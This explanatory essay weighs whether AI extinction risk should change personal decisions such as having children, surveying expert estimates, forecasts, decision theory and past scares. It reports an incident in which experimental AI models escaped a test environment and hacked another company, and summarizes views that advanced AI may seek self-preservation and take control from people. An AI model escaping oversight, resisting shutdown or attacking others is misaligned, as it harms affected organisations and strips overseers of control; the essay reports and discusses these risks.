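# Whether AI risk should change personal decisions such as having children

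## The decision and the reasons that bear on it

Some people who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may end or ruin human life ask whether they should still have children. The same question applies to other plans that pay off only after decades, such as saving for retirement or studying for a long career. Having children is the hardest case because the person who would bear most of the risk does not exist yet and so cannot consent.

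An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills all or most people, or permanently takes control of the future from them. Extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment is a future in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. P(doom), which Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes as Silicon Valley shorthand, is a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People do not always say which they mean, so two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and someone with a short timeline may still expect a good outcome.

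AI risk does not affect the decision for antinatalists, who already believe that having children is generally wrong. It could change the decision for some people who want a child or might want one.

### The alarm of September 2026

Until this autumn, the question mostly concerned people who worked on AI or followed it closely. Two events then brought it to a much wider public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a swarm of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He wrote in a post that those who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his warning the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic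 on keeping AI systems true to human intentions, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that Coxon's post had received more than 110 million views.

A Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried describes people discussing the news in their daily lives. Two parents at a school hockey match in New Jersey stopped their congressman to ask what was going on, and a pastor in Miami took questions about AI at Bible study. The report calls the belief that AI will lead to extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts.

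*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), which CNN published at the end of the month, begins with Molly Kinder, a former think-tank researcher who studies AI's effect on jobs. Kinder read the warnings on her phone a block from the school where she had just dropped off her four-year-old, and "immediately reacted to it as a mother". The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg published a much fuller version in translation. In it, Liz Black, a writer with a son of three and a half, describes the danger as a constant low noise at the back of her mind. She had thought hard before having him and had worried about climate change, among other things, but not about AI. Other parents wrote on internet forums that they felt guilty for bringing a child into this world.

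Nearly everyone in the article already has children, so their question is how to live with the fear and what to do about it. The exception is David Krueger, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Montreal who initiated a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk in 2023. He has no children, partly because he fears what will happen if people lose control of AI systems. His case shows that this worry can contribute to the decision not to have children, but not that it would have been enough on its own.

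The article also cites polling, from the start of September or earlier, in which 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. Later polls found similar concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Politico polled 2,064 adults in mid-September and asked more directly about the destruction of humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

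None of these figures gives a couple a probability they could plan with. Finding it "somewhat likely" that a serious threat will arise is a much weaker claim than expecting it to kill everyone, and one person may call a 2% risk moderate while another would not. Of the respondents in these polls, only the 17% in Politico's gave an answer that implies they think the worst will probably happen.

A sudden rise in fear does not mean that the danger rose as suddenly. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research institute RAND, regards predictions of extinction as prophecies because they all depend on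 untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The attack on Hugging Face was new evidence about how AI systems can behave, but Coxon's post was mostly news about what people inside the companies believe, and prominent researchers had voiced similar beliefs for years. Couples who had already taken those researchers into account had little reason to change their plans in September, though couples who had never heard of them had more to think about.

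### What the heads of AI companies answered

For their documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in March 2026, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked leaders of AI companies whether it is still safe to have children. Lee, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, relayed the answers from Business Insider. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it was a really good time to have children and that she might have another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said yes and was not too worried about a child growing up with AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called having children a wonderful idea.

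Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there is too much uncertainty and advised people to do what they were going to do anyway. He admitted that this answer would not satisfy anyone.

All four had a commercial reason to reassure the public, and a chief executive who told people to stop having children because of his own product would soon lose his job. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger. Dario Amodei's answer is still interesting because he does not think the danger is small. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome as 10% to 25%, so his advice has to rest on something other than a low probability.

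He may mean that nobody can estimate the probability precisely, and that such a vague number should not overturn a plan. That is a weak reason, because a driver who cannot tell whether a bridge will hold does not usually treat the uncertainty as a reason to cross. Or he may mean that a child is worth having even at those odds. That is a much better reason if it is true, but it is a claim about the value of a life, which AI research cannot establish. Either way, the advice helps only people who already had a plan, and a couple who were undecided before they heard of P(doom) will still be undecided.

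Krueger and Amodei both take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but reach different conclusions, so agreement about the danger evidently leaves much of the decision open. The rest depends on which futures are possible, how good or bad each would be, and for whom.

### The possible futures and how to add them up

Extinction would end the child's life, perhaps in childhood. How it happened would also matter to the child, who could suffer for years in a slow extinction but hardly at all in a fast one. Broad and Metz mention an attack with biological weapons and a global drone war, but also a slower course in which AI hoards the world's economic resources and leaves people without food, housing or medicine.

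Disempowerment could mean anything from living comfortably under systems that people can no longer overrule to living wretchedly under them.

AI could also eliminate paid work without killing anyone. A child might finish school and find that no employer needs human workers. Whether that meant poverty would depend on who owned the machines and how governments distributed what they produced. The hopeful case is great prosperity. Altman said in 2025 that his children would never be smarter than AI but would grow up "vastly more capable than we grew up" (Fortune, 2025). Prosperity and job loss could well arrive together, and Americans seem to expect some of both. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. AI may also change less than either optimists or pessimists expect, and the child may have a life much like the parents'.

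The standard way to combine such futures is to calculate their expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10, even though it pays either $100 or nothing.

Applying this to a child requires a zero point, which is usually the threshold of a life worth living, meaning a life whose goods outweigh its evils for the person who lives it. A life can be short, poor or full of trouble and still meet this modest standard. The parents' grief or pride does not count, because the standard concerns what the life is like for the child.

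This example assumes, for illustration only, that a full life is worth 100 to the person who lives it and that a happy life cut short by extinction is worth 20. It ignores other futures. The table shows the expected value of a life at three reference probabilities, a 1%, 10% or 50% chance that AI ends human life within 20 years. The last column shows how low the value of the shortened life would have to be for the expected value to be zero.

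| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Expected value if the shortened life is worth 20 | Value of the shortened life at which the sum is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2 | −9,900 |
| 10% | 92 | −900 |
| 50% | 60 | −100 |

In the 10% row, for example, 0.9 × 100 plus 0.1 × 20 makes 92. An early death lowers the sum, but the sum stays above zero if the short life was itself worth living. Only a miserable short life could bring it down to zero, and at 10% that life would have to be nine times as bad as a full life is good. At 50% it would have to be equally bad. The 100 and the 20 are invented, and a reader may change them, but a worried parent can learn from the exercise that slow and painful futures deserve more attention than quick ones, even if they are less likely.

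Many philosophers would object to the sum itself, on two serious grounds that don't depend on what happens in AI. First, the sum counts the happiness of a person who may never exist as a reason to create that person, which some philosophers deny. Second, it allows a good average to justify a terrible outcome for a particular child, who did not choose the risk.

### The child, the parents and other people

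The reasons so far concern only the child. *Should you have children?*, a decision framework on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, lists three parties in its subtitle: yourself, your child and the world.

The reasons that concern the child are the chance of an early death, the quality of the years before it, and whether the parents wrong the child by taking the risk. Those that concern the parents include love, the wish for a family, exhaustion, fear, and regret over either choice. The decision also affects the partner, any existing children, colleagues, and everyone the new person will help or burden.

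Frightened people tend to confuse reasons about the child with reasons about themselves. The parents who wrote of their guilt were thinking of the child, whereas the worry at the back of Liz Black's mind is a burden on her, and her three-year-old son is unaware of it. A couple might conclude that their child would very probably be glad to be alive and still find that they could not bear the worry. That would be a sound reason not to have a child, but they would do well to recognize that it is about themselves.

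The reasons that reach beyond the parents can be divided into harm to the child and harm the child would cause. The bioethicist Travis Rieder's climate argument for small families rests on the second. A new person in a rich country adds to the emissions that injure others, many of them poor, and will probably have descendants who add more. One family's share is too small to detect in the climate, as critics point out. Rieder replies that people can have reason not to contribute to a great collective harm even when their own contribution makes no noticeable difference. Because he also gives weight to the good of raising a child, he concludes that families should be small but does not ask everyone to forgo having children.

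The worry about AI rests almost wholly on the first. For most couples, having a child does not make an AI catastrophe more likely. Parents whose work might reduce the danger are a small exception, because a child would leave them less time for it.

So the climate argument cannot simply be carried over to AI. Rieder's reasoning gets stronger with each additional child, since each adds emissions. But the chance of extinction is the same for a first child as for a third, so if it is a reason against having children, it applies equally to the first. The objection that one child makes no difference also loses its force, because each child bears the full risk. However, the AI argument faces a problem that Rieder's largely avoids. People harmed by emissions can say that they would have been better off without those emissions. A child born in a dangerous decade cannot say that its parents should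 have given it a safer start by not having it, because then it would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and anyone who thinks that having a child despite the risk wrongs the child has to answer it.

A prospective parent can take the questions in this order. The first is which probability of AI catastrophe to act on and how far to trust it, along with what people did when nuclear war or climate change (on which there are surveys) seemed to threaten their children. The next is what that probability means for a child born now, year by year, and whether a life that may end early is worth starting. Even if it is, the parents may wrong the child by taking the risk, and they still have to decide how much the good of a merely possible life should count in favour of creating it. The parents' own hopes and regrets come next, followed by timing, since a couple who can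 wait may learn more, though waiting has its own drawbacks. Effects on work and on other people come after that. Pensions and degrees can come last because, although they raise many of the same questions about probability and time, a person who saves for an old age that never comes has risked mainly his own money.

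## Choosing a probability to act on

A couple who look for a probability will find estimates from almost zero to 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Comparing two estimates requires checking which event each refers to, by what date, and under what conditions.

### What researchers and forecasters answered

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question was how probable it is that future AI advances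 will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

The spread of answers is more informative than either figure. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%.

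In the previous round, which Korzekwa and colleagues ran in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median has since doubled while the mean has risen by only two points, probably more because respondents tend to pick round numbers than because researchers changed their minds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the newer question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few of them had answered 5% instead.

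The question has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so its answers cannot give the chance that a child born now will be killed by AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates of risk by specific dates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

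Combining the two sets of figures would require weighting them by the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel, gives a figure of 23%, but this is the share of the panel that the experts predicted would later say the world most resembled the rapid scenario, not the probability of that scenario. Even without a weight, the median answers for 2050 range only from 1% to 5% in these two scenarios. Extinction should be less likely than that, since any fast extinction would also count as the death of a tenth of humanity. The figures do not cover disempowerment without mass death.

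The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with results published in 2023, found a similar gap between groups. Experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds, but the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

Some studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a bad cyberattack could cause that loss without killing anyone. Other surveys of researchers, like the polls of the public, contain no probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra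 celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of 103 researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

### What individual estimates refer to

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% has become the most familiar. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he gave it as a personal view, not Anthropic's, and considers the risk from today's models low. His estimate is about future systems, so it already includes a guess about how fast AI will improve.

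Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, agreed that 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

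Others see almost no danger. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Forecasting panel, median expert, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2050 | 1% |
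| Forecasting panel, median expert, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2050 | 5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Williams's condition makes his figure a poor guide for parents. A government considering whether to regulate AI needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A couple cannot decide what governments do, so they need a probability that allows for the chance that governments or companies will act in time.

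The time limit on a forecast is easy to misreport. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above the article gives the period as "this decade", which shortens his ten-year period to about four years.

A worse mistake is to read a date for human-level AI as a date of death. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That forecast concerns what machines can do, and it doesn't imply that a child born in 2026 will die at sixteen. The median researcher in the same survey gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe at any time. The date also changes with the wording of the question. When asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098.

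People also tend to adopt the most vivid estimate. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a very intelligent system tricking someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and that a single mistake ruins the result. A detailed story is easier to believe than a bare number, even though every detail is one more thing that has to happen. But Xing's reply only makes one route to catastrophe less likely, and the total probability depends on all of them.

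### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who were asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI safety and how well they knew certain technical terms. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster regard AI as a tool that its users can control, and tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Those in the other expect advanced AI to act more like an independent agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

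Respondents agreed more on whether the subject deserves attention. Overall, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About this concept, 63% of the respondents knew nothing or only the name. Field suggests that communication about safety should begin with such concepts, which does not go as far as dismissing the sceptics as uninformed.

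The survey does not justify that step. People who find an argument frightening have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Each group knew less about the other's subject, which is a reason to listen to both.

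For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems earlier, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from what they have seen.

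### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Nothing in the past is similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI for forecasters to count cases, as an insurer would. Researchers also have no well-tested theory of how AI and society will develop, like the one astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and they think expressing it as a percentage makes it look more solid than it is.

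Some argue that a good forecasting record does not solve the problem, because forecasters earn their records on questions that come up often and are answered soon. A forecaster who regularly overstates the chance of very rare events may never lose enough points for anyone to notice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that AI experts have no track record in predicting human-level AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

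Humanity's survival to 2036 would disprove a prediction that everyone will be dead by then, but it would hardly count against a prediction of a 10% chance of extinction. A person who said 10% thought survival 90% likely, and a person who said 1% thought it 99% likely. Survival would therefore favour the second person by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, however, is about governments, which they think should not restrict what people may do because of a speculative number that reasonable citizens reject. A couple deciding about their own family restrict nobody else and owe the public no justification. They also have no neutral option. If AI risk is their only reason not to have a child and they have one anyway, they have treated the risk as low enough, even if they never named a number.

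Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the evidence also apply to personal decisions. If nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk, nobody should decide against having a child they want because an estimate rose from 5% to 10%. But these doubts don't show that the risk is small. When an estimate of 10% is unreliable, the true risk could be 0.1% or 40%, and rounding it down to zero is another estimate with even less evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and a couple can look for a decision that does too.

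### Whom to defer to

Non-experts can usually trust a consensus, as Hanania says, but there is no consensus on AI risk. Choosing the best expert does not help much, because it takes expertise to recognise one. Most machine learning researchers know how the systems work but have not studied the arguments about losing control of them. Safety researchers have, but many chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing. Superforecasters are good at a different kind of question.

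The alternative is to combine the estimates. Anyone who thinks that each researcher in the AI Impacts survey is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 18%, rather than the median, 10%. However, a few people who answer 100%, perhaps after little thought, can raise the mean a lot, whereas the median ignores how extreme their answers are. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds. For the three quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, the ordinary average is 12%, the median is 10% and the odds method gives about 7%. These results differ much less than the researchers' own estimates do, so a couple need not agonise over the method.

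People choosing a probability should think harder about whom they have been listening to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard whose audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who attend a talk on extinction are also likely to be more worried than most. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania reports that the makers of the series found interviewees through their own contacts and admit that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

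The same thing happens in the news, since a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% doesn't resign over it and so doesn't get written about. Surveys may err the other way. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less at academic venues than they used to.

Experts who all rely on one argument do not provide independent evidence, even if they are honest and well informed. Suppose someone starts at 1%, and one expert's alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Hearing that expert should raise the estimate to about 2%. Five experts who reached their alarm independently would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the estimate to about 24%. But if all five were convinced by the same book, the estimate should stay close to 2%. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas took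 shape there, told Broad and Metz that many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story more than a decade old. He may be unfair to some of them, but his remark is a good reason to ask whether a newly alarmed expert has new evidence.

Someone who has read the AI Impacts survey learns almost nothing more by asking chatbots for a probability. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including the published surveys.

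### Acting on a range

Some philosophers think that evidence this poor does not justify any single number. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's belief as a range, such as 1% to 10%, and counts every value in it as reasonable. The person then works out the expected value of each option at every probability in the range. If one option is better throughout, the uncertainty does not affect the choice.

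In an invented example, a full life is again worth 100 to the child, but a life that ends in an AI catastrophe is so miserable that it is worth −400. The expected value is 95 at a risk of 1%, 50 at 10% and −150 at 50%, and it reaches zero at 20%. A couple who put the risk between 1% and 10% don't need to agree on a number, because the expected value is positive across that range. If their range is 1% to 50%, the answer depends on which number they choose, so they have to learn more or decide for other reasons.

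One cautious rule for people with a range of probabilities is to judge each option by its lowest expected value. For parents, this means always using the highest probability in the range. The most alarming figure anyone had persuaded them to include would then determine their decision, so the rule is only as good as their reasons for including that figure.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects to using any range of probabilities instead of a single number. He imagines two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person whose range runs from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range, and so may miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would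 consider the two bets together.

It makes sense to base all of one's life plans on the same estimate of AI risk. Someone who decides against having a child as though the risk were 50%, but puts every spare dollar into a pension as though it were 1%, is making inconsistent choices, even if both numbers lie within the range he considers plausible.

### Ten percent and one in a million

Critics sometimes compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs everything on earth. If a big enough stake can make up for any probability, however small, a stranger could get a fortune from someone by promising a big enough miracle. To avoid this, some thinkers ignore probabilities below a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a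 day, a risk such men do not worry about.

A 10% probability is far above the proposed thresholds for ignoring a risk. It is a thousand times Buffon's limit, and people buy insurance against much less likely losses. A one-in-a-million probability, by contrast, is far smaller than the risk a child faces from twenty years of regular family driving, and hardly anyone gives up having children because of cars.

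Parents don't need a threshold to reach this result. Pascal's problem arises when the stake is infinite or includes all future generations, whereas the loss to one child is limited. In the first example, where a full life was worth 100 and a shortened one 20, the child's loss from extinction was 80. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value by 8, while a one-in-a-million chance lowers it by a negligible 0.00008.

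It is hard, though, to justify a figure as low as one in a million. Suppose a sceptic thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate is almost certainly wrong but gives it a 1% chance of being right. That alone makes the risk at least 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher. The sceptic may still be right to carry on as before if he can accept a 0.1% risk, but he can't justify doing so by calling the danger negligible.

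### The three reference probabilities

The 1%, 10% and 50% chances of extinction within 20 years already take into account whatever governments and companies may do to prevent it. They don't include disempowerment, so anyone who fears that would need to add its probability separately.

The table shows one set of assumptions that leads to each estimate of the risk. It covers only extinction through loss of control and leaves out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to make a weapon. The probability of each step is the chance that it happens if the step before it has happened, and multiplying all three probabilities gives the risk.

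| Reference probability | AI that surpasses people arrives within 20 years | People lose control of it | Everyone dies within the 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

The numbers in the table are illustrative. A person can think superhuman AI is as likely as not and still arrive at 1%. Reaching 50% requires confidence at every step, including the last, because AI could take control without killing everyone.

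The 1% figure is close to, and perhaps a little above, what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, because their estimate of 1% to 5% by 2050 was for a less deadly event. The 10% figure is close to Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates, though theirs cover only ten years. The median in the AI Impacts survey is also 10%, but it includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so it implies a lower probability of extinction within 20 years. That probability would be 2.5% if half of the risk were extinction and half of the extinction risk fell within those 20 years. The 50% figure is the estimate of people like Irving, assuming he meant the next few decades.

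For someone with no strong view of their own, a range of 1% to 10% fits this evidence best. The lower end could reasonably be smaller, because the superforecasters gave low estimates in 2023 and many past predictions of catastrophe have failed. Few broad surveys support 50% as a best guess, but enough well-informed people hold that view that a couple should at least know whether they would make the same decision at 50%.

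## What people did under earlier threats

Nuclear war, overpopulation and climate change have all made couples wonder, as some now do about AI, whether the world will last long enough for a child to grow up in it. These cases offer some evidence of how people behave when they fear for the future, and the older ones also show how some confident forecasts of disaster turned out.

### Nuclear war

For 13 days in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary at the time, said some years later, "We're damn lucky to be here" (Reif, 2012).

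Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, studied how the Cuban Missile Crisis affected American births. They reasoned that people who lived near Cuba or military installations had the most reason to fear immediate death. They subtracted the change in births in less exposed states from the change in more exposed ones, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country, such as the economy.

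*We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (Lawrence, 2018) reports that births surged in the more exposed states relative to the others eight to ten months after the crisis, but that the country as a whole showed no effect on average.

The journal version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), instead describes part of the result as a fall in births in states farther from Cuba. Both descriptions can fit the same gap, because the method measures how much two groups of states diverged and gives much less information about which group changed. In 2012 the economists explained the result by suggesting that people who expect to die soon stop caring about the future. By 2017 they had added that people have fewer children when they expect to live through the aftermath of a catastrophe.

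If that is right, fear of a quick extinction by AI would deter few parents and fear of a long disempowerment would deter more. But one fortnight is weak evidence for this. Distance from Cuba is only a stand-in for what people felt, and it also separates the South from the rest of the country, where births may have been changing for other reasons. Research on other disasters, which Lawrence also lists, only partly fits this explanation. Births fell after severe storm warnings, which fits because most people survive a storm and have to deal with the damage. Births rose in Oklahoma County after the 1995 bombing, which fits less well because the attack was over and residents no longer faced a high risk of death.

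Hardly anyone can have planned a family during the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis. A couple who conceived that October may have wanted comfort or taken less care with contraception, and neither would show that they had weighed the child's prospects. The longer experience of living with nuclear weapons, which began in 1945, is closer to the situation of couples who worry about AI. The American baby boom continued through most of the years between 1945 and the crisis. Nuclear fear may still have prevented some births, because prosperity and early marriage were raising the number and could have hidden the effect.

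### Overpopulation

In June 1969, Stephanie Mills told the graduating class of her women's college in Oakland, California, that humanity was breeding itself out of existence. She said she was "terribly saddened" that the "most humane" choice for her was to have no children. Biologist Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb*, published the year before, had strongly influenced her, according to *Commencement, 1969*, an essay in the newsletter Taking Bearings.

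The *Washington Examiner*'s hostile obituary, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), quotes Ehrlich's forecast of vast famines between 1970 and 1985, in which "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". Famines did kill many people in those years, but far fewer than he predicted. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion, and a smaller share of it goes hungry, largely because new crop varieties raised harvests faster than Ehrlich thought possible. Many governments now worry about having too few people. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) names Singapore, China, South Korea and Japan among the countries with very low fertility and shrinking workforces.

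Mills did not change her mind when the famines failed to come. More than three decades after the speech, the Lawrence Journal-World's *True to her cause* described her as a leading environmental writer who had stayed faithful to what she said in it. The New York Review of Books notes that she presented her decision as a sacrifice for the planet, not as a matter of personal freedom. Like Rieder's reason about climate, hers concerns the harm a new person does to others, and it can still hold after a particular prediction of famine proves wrong.

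Someone who gave up a wanted child only because of the famine forecast would have had less to justify the choice once the forecast failed. Mills was 20 when she spoke and would have been about 36 when Ehrlich's forecast period ended in 1985. A woman her age who waited for the forecast to fail completely would have spent most of her fertile years waiting. She could have done better by watching harvests, which were already growing in the 1970s.

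It is hard to say how many people followed Mills. *The Overpopulation Frenzy and American Fertility*, published in The Natural Family, a journal that favours larger families, argues that the scare helped reduce the number of children Americans wanted. That is plausible, but new contraceptives arrived in the same years and women's working lives were changing, so the scare's effect is hard to isolate. The harm is clearer where governments used scenarios like Ehrlich's to justify coercive sterilization, as *Commencement, 1969* points out. A false alarm can do serious damage when people with power over others act on it, which is a further reason to keep a private decision about AI risk separate from a policy for everyone.

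### Climate change and pessimism

In a survey on climate change published in The Lancet Planetary Health in 2024, 52% of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 said they were hesitant to have children. Those who were hesitant may still become parents. Most of the respondents will not make the decision for years, and by then a partner, a job or a friend's baby may matter more to them than the views they gave in the survey.

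To find out whether pessimism leads to fewer births, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Ivanova and Balbo (2024) did this in *Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood*, using Dutch panel data from 2010 to 2022. People who were more pessimistic about the next generation's future were less likely to have a first child in a given year.

The researchers' own summary, the Population Council's *Societal pessimism and the transition to parenthood*, reports that pessimism about society was only weakly related to people's mental health or satisfaction with their finances, and that it had an effect of its own. This counts against the explanation that unhappy or poor people are simply both gloomier and less likely to start a family. The study was not an experiment, however, and some people who remained childless while it lasted will have had a child later. It also doesn't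 isolate climate change, since people can despair of the next generation's future because of housing or politics.

The participants were also clearly more hopeful about their own lives than about society. That gap may explain much of how people respond to hearing about AI. Someone can sincerely give a P(doom) of 10% and still picture an ordinary future for his own family, because he has never applied the number to them.

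Elections provide a cleaner test because an unexpected result changes the mood of millions of people overnight. Marginal Revolution's *Donald Trump and partisan fertility* (2021) presents a study by Gordon Dahl, Runjing Lu and William Mullins of births after Donald Trump's surprise victory in 2016. Annual births rose in Republican-leaning counties relative to Democratic ones by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on how partisan the counties were. Births to Hispanic mothers fell relative to births to other mothers. Expectations therefore seem to affect whether people have children, but only slightly, since most Democrats who would have had a child still had one.

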